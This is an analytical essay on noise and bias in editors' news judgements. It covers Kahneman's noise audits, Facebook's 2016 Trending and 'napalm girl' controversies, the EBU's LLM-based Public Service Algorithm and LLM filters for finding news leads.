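Unlike people, a formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors call the unwanted variation in people's judgements noise. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of software developers who estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take. Their two estimates differed by 71 per cent on average.

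The article also describes "noise audits" at two financial firms. Managers wrote realistic case files, and about 70 professionals at one firm and 50 at the other each put a dollar value on two to four of them, without knowing that the exercise was about consistency. For every pair of employees, the researchers divided the difference between their figures by the average of the two, so a pair who said $600 and $1,000 would differ by 50 per cent. The average differences at the two firms were 48 and 60 per cent, whereas executives had expected 5 to 10 per cent. People with at least five years in the job disagreed about as much as everyone else.

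Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein later wrote a book, also called *Noise* (2021), which includes an audit at an insurance company. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that the median difference was 55 per cent between underwriters pricing the same policy and 43 per cent between adjusters valuing the same claim. The three also asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much expert judgements would vary, and the median answer was 10 per cent.

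The insurance results don't show whether editors would do better or worse than underwriters. Some disagreement between editors is deliberate, as it was between Chua's paper and its sister paper in New York. But if two editors on the same desk would treat the same court filing differently, whether the public hears about it depends on which of them is on duty.

### Bias and noise in one sum

Suppose there is a correct score for how much a story matters to the public, from 0 to 100, and several editors score the story independently. Their bias is the difference between their average score and the correct one. Their noise is the standard deviation of their scores, a measure of how far they scatter around their own average. The usual measure of error squares each editor's mistake and averages the squares:

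mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The formula holds because each editor's error is the shared bias plus that editor's deviation from the group average, and the deviations add up to zero.

If editors have a bias of 10 and noise of 20, their mean squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. Software with a bias of 15 and no noise has an error of 15² = 225. The software's average judgement is further from the correct answer than the editors' average, but it is still the better choice on this measure because its lack of noise more than offsets its larger bias.

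Now suppose the right standard changes, as advocates of human direction expect. If the editors follow the change and the software does not, the software's bias might grow to 30 and its error to 900. It would do worse than the editors once its bias passed about 22, because 22.4² is roughly 500, the editors' error. The software's advantage therefore depends on how fast the standard changes and how often someone updates the system.

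Averaging the judgements of several editors would also help. In an interview in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman says that using 12 underwriters for the same risk would remove the noise and leave the bias, and that Google gets at least four people to assess each job candidate independently. Averaging four independent judgements halves the noise. Four editors with a bias of 10 and individual noise of 20 would have an error of 100 + 100 = 200, below the software's original 225. Twelve editors would reduce the error to about 133, because averaging never removes all the noise. A newsroom could hardly afford this for every council story, but it could for the few decisions that might ruin someone's life.

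Total error also leaves out who suffers from the errors. If editors are noisy, a good story about tenants may fail on Monday and succeed with a different editor on Tuesday. But when software scores stories about tenants too low, every such story fails at every newsroom that bought it. A newsroom might reasonably accept a somewhat larger total error to avoid always overlooking the same people.

### Judging without a right answer

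All these calculations need a correct answer. Parolees reoffend or they don't, and students get grades, but a decision about publication usually has no correct answer. The police finished investigating Flood without recommending charges, which helped to settle a question of fact but not whether *The Times* had been right to name him in 2006. According to Recht, Meehl limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible outcomes, and thought experts indispensable for open-ended ones.

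Some newsroom work does have outcomes. Software might predict whether a tip will lead to documents, whether a figure will need correcting or how many people will click on a headline. Clicks are the easiest to count, and if a newsroom scores its software on them, applying metrical determinism will select the procedure that gets the most clicks.

Even where there are outcomes, newsrooms see only some of them. Kahneman and his co-authors point out that loan officers almost never learn what happens to the applicants they turn down. Editors rarely learn what a rejected story would have revealed. The attention a front-page story gets can also seem to confirm the editors' choice, though some of it comes from the placement.

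Dawes thought formulas could help even when nobody can measure success. His example was a 1974 dispute in Denver over police bullets. The police wanted a new type that would be better at stopping someone from shooting back, and opponents said it would cause far worse injuries. Both sides found ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets. Hammond and Adelman, researchers who studied the dispute, asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and arrived at three criteria: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and not harming bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated each bullet on each criterion. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the criteria equally. The winning bullet was better at stopping people than the one the police were using and less likely to injure them, and the city council and the other parties accepted it.

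Editors could separate values from facts in the same way. They might agree that it matters how many people a story affects, how serious the harm is and whether anyone else is likely to report it, and leave reporters or an LLM to rate each story on those points. Kahneman and colleagues call a formula of this kind a "reasoned rule", and recommend choosing perhaps six to eight variables and weighting them equally. But the successes they report are in hiring, forecasting elections and predicting football games, where the outcome eventually becomes known. Denver was also lucky that one bullet was better than the existing one on everything the two sides cared about, whereas *The Times* had to choose between naming Flood and leaving his name out.

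A noise audit can be done without knowing the correct answer. Kahneman and his co-authors compare it to looking at bullet holes after someone has erased the target. If the holes are widely scattered, most of the shots must have missed. An editor could give the same 20 story ideas to five colleagues, ask them to score the ideas without conferring, and look at the spread. A narrow spread would be less informative, because the colleagues could all be making the same mistake, such as overlooking the same community.

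Software can also expose criteria that editors do not know they are using. Henry Wallace suggested in 1923 that a statistical model could show "what is on the corn judge's mind". A newsroom could fit a model to a year of accepted and rejected stories, and might discover that the wealth of a neighbourhood predicted acceptance better than the seriousness of what happened there. It should be wary of the exact weights because, as Dawes notes, very different weights can produce similar rankings. If two formulas use the same two unrelated criteria, and one double-weights the first while the other double-weights the second, their scores still correlate at .80. Editors who argue about weights may therefore disagree about fewer stories than they expect.

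### Agreeing with editors and being right

Someone who wants an LLM to judge stories will probably test it by comparing its scores with those of experienced editors. High agreement would show that the model can stand in for those editors, but not that the editors were right. This distinction is easy to forget when the editors' scores are the only ones available.

In every row of Dawes's table, the formula built to imitate the judges predicted outcomes less accurately than equal weights did. The formula removed the judges' inconsistency but kept their way of weighting the evidence, and random weights did about as well as theirs or better. Dawes could see this only because he had the students' grades and the patients' diagnoses. News judgements usually have no comparable outcomes to check against, and the same is true of the algorithm that public broadcasters have used to score stories by editorial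 values.

When an LLM's score differs from an editor's, the LLM may be wrong or may have picked up something the editor missed. Nobody can tell which from the score alone, so someone has to read the story and compare the reasons. LLMs can be noisy too, since they often choose words partly at random and can respond differently to small changes in wording. A newsroom could audit the model for noise by giving it the same story several times with slightly reworded instructions.

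Agreement also affects how useful software is as a second opinion. In the earlier example, the editors had a bias of 10 and noise of 20, and the software had a bias of 15. Averaging one editor's score with the software's reduces the noise to 10. If both lean the same way, the combined bias is 12.5 and the error is about 256, which is worse than the software alone. If they lean in opposite directions, the combined bias is 2.5 and the error falls to about 106. An LLM trained to copy the editors would tend to lean the way they do, so it would add less to their judgement than one with different faults.

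Pollock quotes Meehl's account of an early study by Melton in which 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 first-year students. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three were not significantly better. When counsellors knew the equation's prediction before making their own, they tended to do worse than the equation, though this result was only of borderline significance. But poor predictors who were allowed to use the statistical table did as well as the good ones. A formula may therefore help the weakest editors most, though using it without human adjustment might sometimes be the most accurate option.

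That option is much less attractive when the standard can change. The editors in the worked example beat the outdated software only because they had kept up with the change. Recht warns that professionals who defer to automated rules for a long time lose expertise and become complacent. Editors may also start accepting whatever the software suggests, a tendency known as automation bias. A newsroom could guard against both problems by having editors score some stories before they see the software's answer, which would also keep the two opinions independent enough to be worth averaging.

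## Facebook in 2016: the Trending list and the war photograph

In late August 2016, Facebook dismissed the editors who worked on its Trending list, and within three days the list was promoting a false story about a television presenter. Less than two weeks later, the company deleted one of the best-known photographs of the Vietnam War from the pages of a newspaper and the Norwegian prime minister. People at Facebook had approved the false story, and a person had made the initial decision to remove the photograph, although critics blamed algorithms for both.

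### What the Trending editors did

Trending, which Facebook launched in January 2014, was a short list of topics in the corner of the site. Facebook (2016) explained how the list worked in a letter to US senator John Thune. An algorithm looked for topics that people were suddenly posting about much more, and put them in a queue. From mid-2014 it also added topics from the headlines of selected news sites. A team of contractors reviewed the queue, and software then chose which of the approved topics to show each user.

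The algorithm was poor at distinguishing news from routine patterns, such as the rise in mentions of #lunch around noon every day. Reviewers rejected as many as half of the topics because they made no sense at the time or repeated another topic. They wrote a short description of each topic they accepted and corrected the algorithm's mistakes. When a towelette from the missing Malaysia Airlines flight turned up in Australia, the algorithm labelled the topic "Western Australia". The team added "Ferguson", after the shooting of the teenager Michael Brown there, because the algorithm missed subjects that people discussed heavily for a long time.

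Reviewers had less discretion in rating a topic's importance. They checked ten news sites, including BBC News, Fox News and *The New York Times*. A topic that led the coverage on five of them got a small boost, and one that led on all ten got a larger one. Facebook therefore relied partly on other companies' editors to judge importance.

On 9 May 2016, Gizmodo published claims by former contractors that Facebook's Trending team routinely kept conservative topics off the list. Facebook examined more than 3,000 of the reviewers' decisions and found that they had approved liberal and conservative topics at almost the same rate. This is weak evidence against the claims, because Facebook was investigating itself and the two sets of topics may not have been equally newsworthy. Facebook did admit to a different slant. Until July 2015, reviewers could accept a topic only if a news organisation, a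 primary source or a verified account had written one of the first 12 posts about it. This may have delayed or kept out stories that the big outlets were not covering.

Facebook responded by giving the reviewers less discretion. It promised to stop using the ten news sites and a list of more than a thousand outlets. It also decided to delete a guideline that let reviewers hold back a topic from an unreliable source. Reviewers had rarely used it, according to the letter, and it gave them more discretion than the company had intended.

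### Three articles from any source

On 26 August, Facebook's *Search FYI* announced that Trending would become "more automated". Software would take excerpts from news stories, so nobody would need to write descriptions, but people would still check that each topic concerned a current event. The company wanted to offer the list in more countries, and said the change would let its team "make fewer individual decisions about topics". Quartz's *Facebook is trying to get rid of bias in Trending news* reported that Facebook had laid off the whole editorial staff, 15 to 18 contractors, and that engineers would do the remaining checks.

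By Monday the list was promoting an article claiming that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for secretly supporting Hillary Clinton. The Washington Times (2016) pointed out that the article, from the partisan site End the Fed, misspelled Kelly's name in its second sentence. Facebook apologised the same day.

The reviewers had followed their instructions. According to The Ringer's *Sometimes, the bots can't fix it* (2016), they checked that posts about Kelly existed, but not that the posts were true. The new rule required reviewers to accept any topic with at least three recent articles from any source, or with one recent article and five related posts, according to a *Washington Post* article that the Daily Herald ran as *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors*. The new team did not vet the articles, whereas the old team had checked topics against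 Google News and other outlets and could reject biased or clickbait articles that the software had picked.

A human reviewer could have stopped the Kelly topic, but the rule gave them no reason to. It had them count articles, which a few lines of code could have done just as well.

The *Post*'s reporters also logged every story that trended on four accounts during working hours from 31 August to 22 September. They found five fake stories and three badly inaccurate ones. One of the fakes came from a satirical sports site. Another claimed that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had been a controlled demolition. Fortune (2016) reported the day before the anniversary that Facebook had responded by removing the whole topic "as a temporary step". The reporters warned that they had probably missed some hoaxes, because each user saw a different list.

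The audit's bigger limitation is that nobody had made the same count while the editors were there. Facebook also changed the reviewers and the rule at the same time. Experienced editors might have let the Kelly story through too if the company had told them to accept anything with three articles. The episode is good evidence that software that measured popularity still needed people to judge whether a story was news and whether it was true. It is weaker evidence about what software can do now, since an LLM could probably recognize that #lunch isn't news and might have flagged the Kelly article as suspicious.

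In January 2017, Facebook announced in *Continuing Our Updates to Trending* (2017) that everyone in a region would see the same Trending topics, so that people would not miss important ones. By May, according to Facebook's *Update on Trending* (2017), the software was choosing stories using factors that included engagement with the article, engagement with its publisher, and whether other articles linked to it. A false story from a popular publisher could do well on all of these factors.

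Facebook announced on 1 June 2018 that it would close Trending the following week. Hardiman (2018), in *Removing Trending From Facebook*, explained that the list was available in only five countries, accounted for less than 1.5 per cent of clicks to news publishers on average, and had become less and less useful to people. CJR's *Facebook kills its Trending Topics feature* (2018) suggested that the controversies may also have contributed. Neither account shows that removing the editors caused the decline.

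### Who deleted the photograph

Nick Ut of the Associated Press took the photograph in June 1972. It shows children running from a napalm attack, including nine-year-old Kim Phuc, who is naked. It won a Pulitzer Prize. In August 2016 the Norwegian author Tom Egeland included it in a Facebook post about seven photographs that changed the history of warfare. Facebook removed the picture. When Egeland reposted it with criticism of the decision, Facebook suspended him for 24 hours and then for three more days, according to Gillespie's *Custodians of the Internet*.

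When the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten* reported on the suspension and used the photograph, Facebook told it to remove or pixelate the image. In *#DearMark*, an open letter to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the newspaper's editor-in-chief wrote that the demand arrived on a Wednesday morning and that Facebook deleted the article less than 24 hours later, before he had replied (Hansen, 2016). The letter filled the paper's front page on Friday 9 September. Erna Solberg, the prime minister, posted the picture herself, and Facebook deleted that too. Digital Trends reported that she accused the company of editing "our common history". Facebook restored the photograph that Friday.

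A person reported Egeland's post and a person at Facebook chose to delete it, according to WAMC's *With 'Napalm Girl,' Facebook Humans (Not Algorithms) Struggle To Be Editor* (2016), a report by the US broadcaster NPR. Hansen had blamed, among other things, "algorithms encoded in your office in California". Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of policy, had told NPR that people carried out nearly all removals, with exceptions such as spam attacks. Toh (2016), in *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform's Biggest Content Controversies*, an article written with Reuters, also attributes the first removal to a front-line monitor. Software sorted the complaints and sent them to teams in Dublin, Hyderabad, Austin and Menlo Park.

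It is less clear how Facebook found the later copies. In a statement printed by Fortune (2016), the company said it would restore the photograph and "adjust our review mechanisms", which would take time. Software may therefore have helped to catch copies after a person had ruled against the picture.

The monitors were applying a strict rule. Facebook told *Aftenposten*, in a notice quoted in MaltaToday's *Facebook criticised for deleting ‘napalm girl’ photo*, that it would remove any photograph showing "fully nude genitalia or buttocks, or fully nude female breast". The company received more than a million complaints a day and trained its monitors to use as little discretion as possible. Their decisions had very little noise, in Kahneman's sense, since an author, a newspaper and a prime minister all got the same treatment. Facebook later said the removals were a mistake, but an audit of how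 much the monitors disagreed would not have found it.

Two former employees told Reuters that Facebook's trainers had used this photograph as an example of what to remove. The trainers acknowledged its historical significance, but said it broke the rules because it showed a naked child, in distress, photographed without her consent. Facebook declined to comment. If the former employees are right, someone had foreseen the case and decided against an exception, so it only looks like the problem Hart described, in which a rule's makers had not thought of an important exception. The reasons were serious, though Kim Phuc herself had criticised the ban, which weakens the point about consent. Either way, the monitors had no power to change the standard, which gave no weight to history, and software applying it would also have deleted the picture.

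Hansen wanted Facebook to adopt different rules for different countries and to treat editors differently from other users. An exemption for editors would have protected *Aftenposten* but not Egeland. Hansen also argued that editors must weigh the pros and cons of publication in every case, which would require a large staff at Facebook's scale. Reviewing a million complaints a day at one minute each would occupy about 2,080 people for eight hours a day. Some decisions take longer, and *The Times* surely spent more than a minute deciding whether to name Flood.

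The hardest cases went to a group of at least five senior executives. But users could appeal only action against a whole profile or page, not the removal of a single post. Facebook restored the picture Egeland had posted after a front-page letter and a protest by Solberg, Norway's prime minister. A user without such prominent support would probably have had to accept the removal. Justin Osofsky, one of the executives, called the removal of Egeland's post a "mistake", and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, apologised to Solberg.

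### Weighing news value against harm

Facebook restored the photograph but kept its rule on nudity. It said that a picture of a naked child would normally break the rule, but that the value of sharing this one outweighed the value of protecting people by removing it. Toh reports that in October 2016 Osofsky and another executive, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would give more weight to news value when deciding whether to block posts. Osofsky had already conceded that there was often "no clear line" between images of nudity or violence that are historically significant and those that are not.

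The exception became the newsworthiness allowance of Meta, Facebook's parent company since 2021. It lets Meta leave up a post that breaks its rules if the public interest in the post outweighs the risk of harm. The published policy tells staff to consider, among other things, whether the post warns of an imminent threat to public health or safety, whether it voices a view under debate in a political process, and whether the country is at war or has a free press. Like the British press code, the policy lists considerations without giving them weights.

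In June 2022, the Oversight Board, a panel Meta set up to review its content decisions, examined one use of the allowance. The post was a video of a badly injured civilian in Sudan, published after the military coup there, with a caption urging people not to trust the army. Meta's software flagged it, a human moderator reviewed it, and Meta removed it under its rule on graphic violence. After the user appealed, Meta granted an allowance and eventually restored the video behind a warning screen. The board agreed with that outcome because the video documented a human rights abuse and the screen protected people who did not want to see it.

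The board was less happy with the allowance itself. Meta had granted only 17 under its graphic violence rule in a year, while removing tens of millions of posts. The board concluded that an exception granted so rarely could not protect this kind of material at scale, and recommended changing the rule to expressly allow videos that document abuses. Ordinary moderators could then apply the exception, and perhaps software could too. But someone would have to describe in advance which videos qualify, and that description may not cover the next photograph like Ut's.

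When Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its fact-checkers in the United States, it also said its software would stop searching for less serious violations and the company would wait for users to report them. This change reduces the number of removals that software can start, but it would not have saved Egeland's post, because a person reported it.

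## A public broadcasters' algorithm that scores news by editorial values

In 2016, Facebook's reviewers had to accept any topic with three recent articles, whatever the articles said. A group of European public broadcasters has since tried a different approach, which they call the Public Service Algorithm. Senior editors wrote down what makes a story valuable to the public, and engineers had LLMs score articles against that description.

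The algorithm was built for A European Perspective, a news exchange led by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Editors in one country pick stories from another and republish them in their own language. The exchange takes in about 2,000 stories a day (Mel and Noir, 2025, *Public Service Algorithm*). Slides by Jiménez and López Garrido, in *Innovation in Digital News*, suggest that editors were picking about 41 of them, so even without the algorithm, editors would not have read every story carefully.

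### Four criteria and twenty points

The project began as a partnership between Swedish Radio and France Télévisions, which wanted software to reflect the six values that EBU members had agreed on in 2012: universality, independence, excellence, diversity, accountability and innovation. A committee made up mainly of senior editors started drafting criteria in 2022 and settled on four. A story can score from 0 to 5 points on each.

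| Criterion | What it looks for | One point for each of these |
|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | Expert, factual explanation of important issues | Verifiable facts; essential details; an expert voice; at least two sources, all named; broader insights |
| Diversity | Under-reported communities and new voices | Focus on an ethnic or linguistic minority; focus on a disadvantaged age group or a disability; focus on a gender or sexual minority; personal testimony; details of the community's vulnerability or the impact on it |
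| Cross-border relevance | Something that matters to a wider European audience | Human rights, democracy or the rule of law; detailed explanation of a social or political challenge; a local or national response to a global issue; impact on people across Europe; original reporting |
| Forward looking | Constructive approaches to universal problems | How those involved will act; a constructive approach; an innovative response to a listed challenge, such as climate change; a way to improve everyday life; enough background |

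An LLM reads an English version of the article and scores it with a separate prompt for each criterion. It writes its reasons before the score because LLMs generally answer better that way. An editor can then read the reasons and change the score. Mel and Noir expect editors to choose stories using a score threshold, but they don't specify one, and they leave using the scores in recommendation systems to future research.

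Three of the five diversity points depend on which group the story is about. An excellent report on a Roma community, with testimony and a full account of its difficulties, would normally get 3. To get 5, it would also have to focus on an age group or disability and on a gender or sexual minority. A report on poor tenants who belong to none of the listed groups could get at most 2.

The algorithm also gives no point for exposing wrongdoing or making someone in power explain themselves. The nearest is the point for human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exchange's own editorial principles call for stories that examine how government decisions affect citizens. The full definition of cross-border relevance mentions the decisions of European institutions, but none of the five points under it does. Watchdog journalism can still score well, but only by meeting other criteria.

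### Did the editors agree with each other?

Mel and Noir, who both work for the EBU, tested the system on 30 randomly chosen articles and invited 30 experienced editors from the exchange to score them. Twenty-seven took part, but many skipped articles, and one scored only three. Mel and Noir report more than 4,000 ratings, but 30 editors scoring 30 articles on four criteria could have produced at most 3,600. The real number was probably nearer 2,100. The 293 zeros for diversity made up 55.1 per cent of the ratings on that criterion, which implies about 530 ratings for each criterion.

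To measure agreement, they used an intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. The version they chose shows how far one can rely on the panel's average:

R = A / (A + D/k)

Here A is the variance between articles, D is the variance from editors scoring the same article differently, and k is the number of editors averaged. Averaging reduces noise, so a large panel can have a high R even if its members disagree a lot. Setting k to 1 gives the reliability of a single editor.

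Mel and Noir left out editors with too many gaps and don't say how many remained. The last two columns below show the results of applying the formula to their results, assuming 10 and 20 editors remained, respectively.

| Criterion | Panel's average | One editor, if k was 10 | One editor, if k was 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | .942 | .62 | .45 |
| Cross-border relevance | .891 | .45 | .29 |
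| Diversity | .791 | .27 | .16 |
| Forward looking | .747 | .23 | .13 |

The researchers rate agreement below 0.5 as poor. The panel as a whole could tell which articles were forward looking, but a newsroom that relied on whichever editor was on duty would get something close to that editor's personal taste. One editor's diversity scores averaged 0.18 and another's averaged 3.2. Agreement was low partly because most articles scored 0 or 1 for diversity and for being forward looking, which left few real differences to agree about.

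In-depth analysis was the easiest criterion, probably because a reader can check several of its points directly, such as whether the article names two sources. Whether an approach is "constructive" depends much more on the reader's opinion.

### Did the models agree with the editors?

The researchers ran eight models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large, Mistral NeMo, Command R+, Qwen 2.5 72B and WizardLM-2. All date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

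Mel and Noir describe in words, without figures, how closely the models agreed with the editors on each criterion. The models agreed closely on in-depth analysis, though they sometimes scored short or simple articles too high, and they did fairly well on cross-border relevance. Like the editors, they had most trouble with diversity and with judging whether an article was forward looking. They tended to score diversity lower than the editors did, perhaps because they missed signs of it that the text did not spell out, and some models consistently gave articles too low a score on the forward-looking criterion.

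The researchers also see a sign of alignment in the many zeros that both models and editors gave for diversity and for being forward looking. This is weak evidence, because a program that gave every article 0 would match the editors' most common score on both criteria. Command R+ came close to doing this for forward looking, where its average score was 0.14.

Comparing the highest-scoring articles is the better test. Mel and Noir averaged each article's scores and compared the editors' top five with each model's. Qwen and Mistral NeMo each picked four of the editors' five (the paper gives this as 75 per cent, but it is 80). GPT-4o and both Llama models picked three, and the others picked two. Choosing five of the 30 articles at random would match fewer than one on average. Even the weakest models did better than that, but one different choice changes a model's result by 20 percentage points.

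Six of the eight models put Article 28 in their top five, but the editors did not. Only one model, WizardLM-2, shared the editors' choice of Article 01. The models may have a common flaw that adding more of them to the panel would not correct. Or the editors, whose choices are not necessarily right, may have overlooked something in Article 28 that the models detected.

### Changing the weights

The following example uses the system's real points, but the stories, scores, weights and thresholds are all invented.

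A regional broadcaster reports that a town council hid tests showing contaminated water in a housing block where most residents are Roma. The reporter's sources are the test results, a named hydrologist, interviews with residents, and a council employee who insists on anonymity.

The story scores 4 for in-depth analysis, with points for facts, essential details, the expert and broader insights, but none for sources because one is unnamed. It scores 3 for diversity, with points for the minority, the testimony and the account of the harm. It also scores 3 for cross-border relevance, because it involves human rights, explains a social problem in detail and is original reporting. Its only forward-looking point is for background, because the council refuses to comment and nobody has proposed a solution.

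A second story describes how three cities cut heating bills by using warm waste water. It is well reported and full of practical detail, but includes no testimony from residents.

| Criterion (invented scores) | Contaminated water | Heating bills |
|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | 4 | 4 |
| Diversity | 3 | 0 |
| Cross-border relevance | 3 | 4 |
| Forward looking | 1 | 5 |

A story's score is a weighted average, S = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄), where each x is the score on one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. Suppose the site accepts stories that score at least 3.

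| Standard (invented) | Contaminated water | Heating bills | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2.75 | 3.25 | Heating bills |
| In-depth analysis and diversity count double | 3.00 | 2.83 | Contaminated water |
| Forward looking removed | 3.33 | 2.67 | Contaminated water |

The LLM's scores are the same in every row, so even if they were all correct, the choice between the stories would depend on who picked the weights. With equal weights, lowering the threshold to 2.5 would let both stories through. The choice of weights matters when two stories are good in different ways, as an exposé and a report on a clever solution usually are, although Dawes was right that different weights often produce similar rankings overall.

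A fixed threshold may also affect how reporters work. Under equal weights, the water story would reach exactly 3 if the council employee agreed to be named, or if the reporter added a paragraph about a town that had fixed a similar problem. The added paragraph might improve the story, but the employee could lose their job if named. This could become a practical problem, since Jiménez and López Garrido list a later stage in which the algorithm would help journalists make sure their stories included the key objectives.

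### What gets lost in writing it down

In *The Algorithmic Gut Feeling*, Møller Hartley and Bonde Thylstrup (2024) studied data scientists at *Ekstra Bladet*, a Danish tabloid, between February and November 2022, when the newspaper was developing recommendation systems and tools for generating text. They found that the data scientists relied on their own gut feeling, much like journalists' unspoken news values, when they turned journalism into models. Friction arose over how to define ethics for an algorithm, how to categorise relevance, and how to put together "a good mix" for the front page.

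Senior editors wrote the criteria for the Public Service Algorithm, which deals with part of this problem. But someone still had to turn their short definitions into longer prompts. Mel and Noir say they took care to extend the definitions faithfully, and acknowledge that translating them for an LLM remains difficult. The prompt for forward-looking stories includes an instruction to exclude stories "considered negative or repetitive", which is not in the editors' guide. A model that followed this instruction literally could give the water story a lower score for being bad news.

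The scoring rates each article separately, so it does not account for the mix of stories on the page. The ten highest-scoring stories of the day might all be about heating. An editor would notice the repetition, but nothing in the twenty points would stop the system from choosing all ten.

The EBU's measure of "diversity" is also narrower than the word suggests, because it rewards coverage of particular communities. A page could score highly even if every story took the same view of migration. Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh (2026), in *Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design*, point out that designers can define diversity in several ways, including by the range of sources or the range of interpretations.

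The chapter also separates values centred on the news organisation from those centred on the audience, drawing on Bastian's earlier interview study. It says designers need to establish who should promote each value before deciding which values to build in. For the EBU, this would mean deciding, for example, whether the software or the editor should be responsible for keeping the page varied.

Bastian and colleagues contrast an explicit formula for ranking stories with an LLM, which remains a black box however careful its instructions are. The EBU's system combines the two by averaging four scores from an LLM. Anyone can check the averaging, but not fully how the model decided that an article offered "broader insights". The model's written reasons help an editor spot a bad score, though even a convincing reason may not be what produced the score.

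Even so, I think the written criteria are much better than an unexplained ranking. Because the rule is written down, people can see the problem with how it treats anonymous sources. A broadcaster that objects can propose a different rule, which the committee can accept or reject. If an editor silently passes over stories with unnamed sources, colleagues may never find out.

YEP News, the EBU's public website for stories from the exchange, also uses a Constructive News Algorithm, which learned from thousands of articles that journalism experts had rated. YEP News claims an accuracy of around 88 per cent. An algorithm that learns from examples could pick up considerations that the experts never wrote down, but any prejudices it picked up would be harder to find than a missing point in a table.

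Editors using the Public Service Algorithm could account for some considerations that its written criteria leave out. They can raise the water story's score, for example, because they know it matters. But if they keep doing this for exposés, the committee should probably add a point for exposing wrongdoing. Otherwise the published criteria will increasingly differ from the standard editors actually use and become less useful as an explanation.

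### Use on YEP News

The algorithm has been used outside the experiment. EBU's *YEP News* (2025) announced the site in March 2025, with eleven contributing organisations and stories in five languages. An undated leaflet, YEP News' *The Public Service Algorithm (PSA)*, says that the system scores every article in the exchange and that the site is "currently testing it" to preselect what readers see.

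The algorithm therefore acts as a filter, with some limits. The site's editorial framework (YEP News, 2024) gives prominence to stories that a person has supervised and lets participating broadcasters rearrange what readers in their own countries see. It describes algorithms as a supplement to human intervention. For automatically selected stories, it says that people will "verify different levels of compliance", which leaves open whether anyone approves each story before it appears.

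Nobody is likely to check all the rejected stories, because checking 2,000 articles a day at one minute each would take more than 33 hours. But unless editors read at least a small sample of the low-scoring stories, they will correct only the scores that were too high.

Mel and Noir also want to study how readers respond to the stories the system selects. This could show whether anyone reads them, which matters to a public broadcaster. But if the EBU adjusted the weights to increase traffic, it would bring back the standard the algorithm was meant to replace.

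The Journalism Trust Initiative, which runs a certification scheme for news organisations, has announced that certified outlets in the EU will also be able to share their stories through YEP News. If the algorithm scores those stories, it will apply public broadcasters' criteria to the work of newsrooms that may have had no part in setting those criteria.

The EBU was still presenting the algorithm as new in 2026. In *Shaping AI in Public Service Media* (2026), its description of a session on 28 May, the EBU promised to "introduce the idea of" a Public Service Algorithm. It is unclear whether YEP News still uses the scores to select stories, or whether the committee has revised the criteria since the 2025 experiment.

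## Machine filters for finding news: a trade-press experiment and Reuters' Fact Genie

The EBU's algorithm scores stories that journalists have already written. Reporters also have to find stories, and many spend part of each day skimming press releases, trade publications and alerts that are mostly useless to them. An LLM could scan all of this material and pass on only the promising items. This would save a lot of time, but reporters would see only what the software classed as promising.

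### Writing news values into a prompt

Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, tested a filter of this kind on a narrow beat, the use of generative AI in newsrooms. Over three months they collected 63 articles from trade sources such as the Google News Initiative, the Online News Association and the Reuters Institute. They defined a lead as any specific way a newsroom could use generative AI, and found 144 in the articles.

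Their prompt told an LLM to list the leads in an article, describe each one's strengths, problems and effect on the newsroom, and rate its newsworthiness from 1 to 5. The rating drew on four news values:

- timeliness, which the prompt described as relevance to contemporary issues
- impact on many people, good or bad
- potential for controversy
- generalizability, meaning that a general audience could understand it

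The prompt included an instruction to weight generalizability twice as heavily as the other criteria but no formula for doing so, so the weighting depended on how the model interpreted the instruction. The EBU's system, by contrast, awards a point for each feature.

The researchers ran the prompt on five OpenAI models, using 20 articles chosen at random from the collection. Three of the researchers found 75 leads in those articles and rated each one. The team had refined the prompt on articles from the same collection, so the models may have done better than they would on unfamiliar material.

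### What an F1 of 0.94 measures

Precision is the share of the leads a model lists that are real, and recall is the share of the real leads that it lists. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model, o3, listed 72 of the 75 leads and seven others that the researchers did not recognise. Its precision was 72/79 = 0.91, its recall was 72/75 = 0.96, and its F1 was 0.94. F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. A model that listed one correct lead and nothing else would have perfect precision but an F1 of about 0.03.

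| Model | Leads found | Leads missed | False leads | F1 | Same rating as the researchers' average | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72 | 3 | 7 | .94 | 44% | 86% |
| o4-mini | 65 | 10 | 2 | .92 | 46% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65 | 10 | 11 | .86 | 16% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 24 | 7 | .77 | 14% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 60 | 15 | 24 | .75 | 37% | 80% |

These F1 scores provide little evidence about the models' news judgement. To find a lead, a model had to identify an article that described a use of generative AI in a newsroom, whether or not anyone would want to read about it.

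F1 also gives missed and false leads equal weight, although a reporter can delete a false lead in seconds and may never recover a missed one. The o3 and o4-mini models had almost the same F1 score, but o4-mini missed more than three times as many leads. GPT-5, the newest of the five models, had the lowest F1, so a newsroom can't assume that a newer model will work better with an old prompt.

### How close is "within one point"?

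The newsworthiness ratings are a better test of judgement, but the 92 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks because it allows a one-point margin, which is large on a five-point scale. A rating of 3 is within one point of both 2 and 4, and a reporter might discard an item rated 2 but spend an afternoon on one rated 4.

If two people each rate a lead by picking a whole number from 1 to 5 at random, there are 25 equally likely pairs of ratings. The ratings match in five pairs and differ by one point in another eight, so they are within one point of each other in 13 of the 25 pairs, or 52 per cent.

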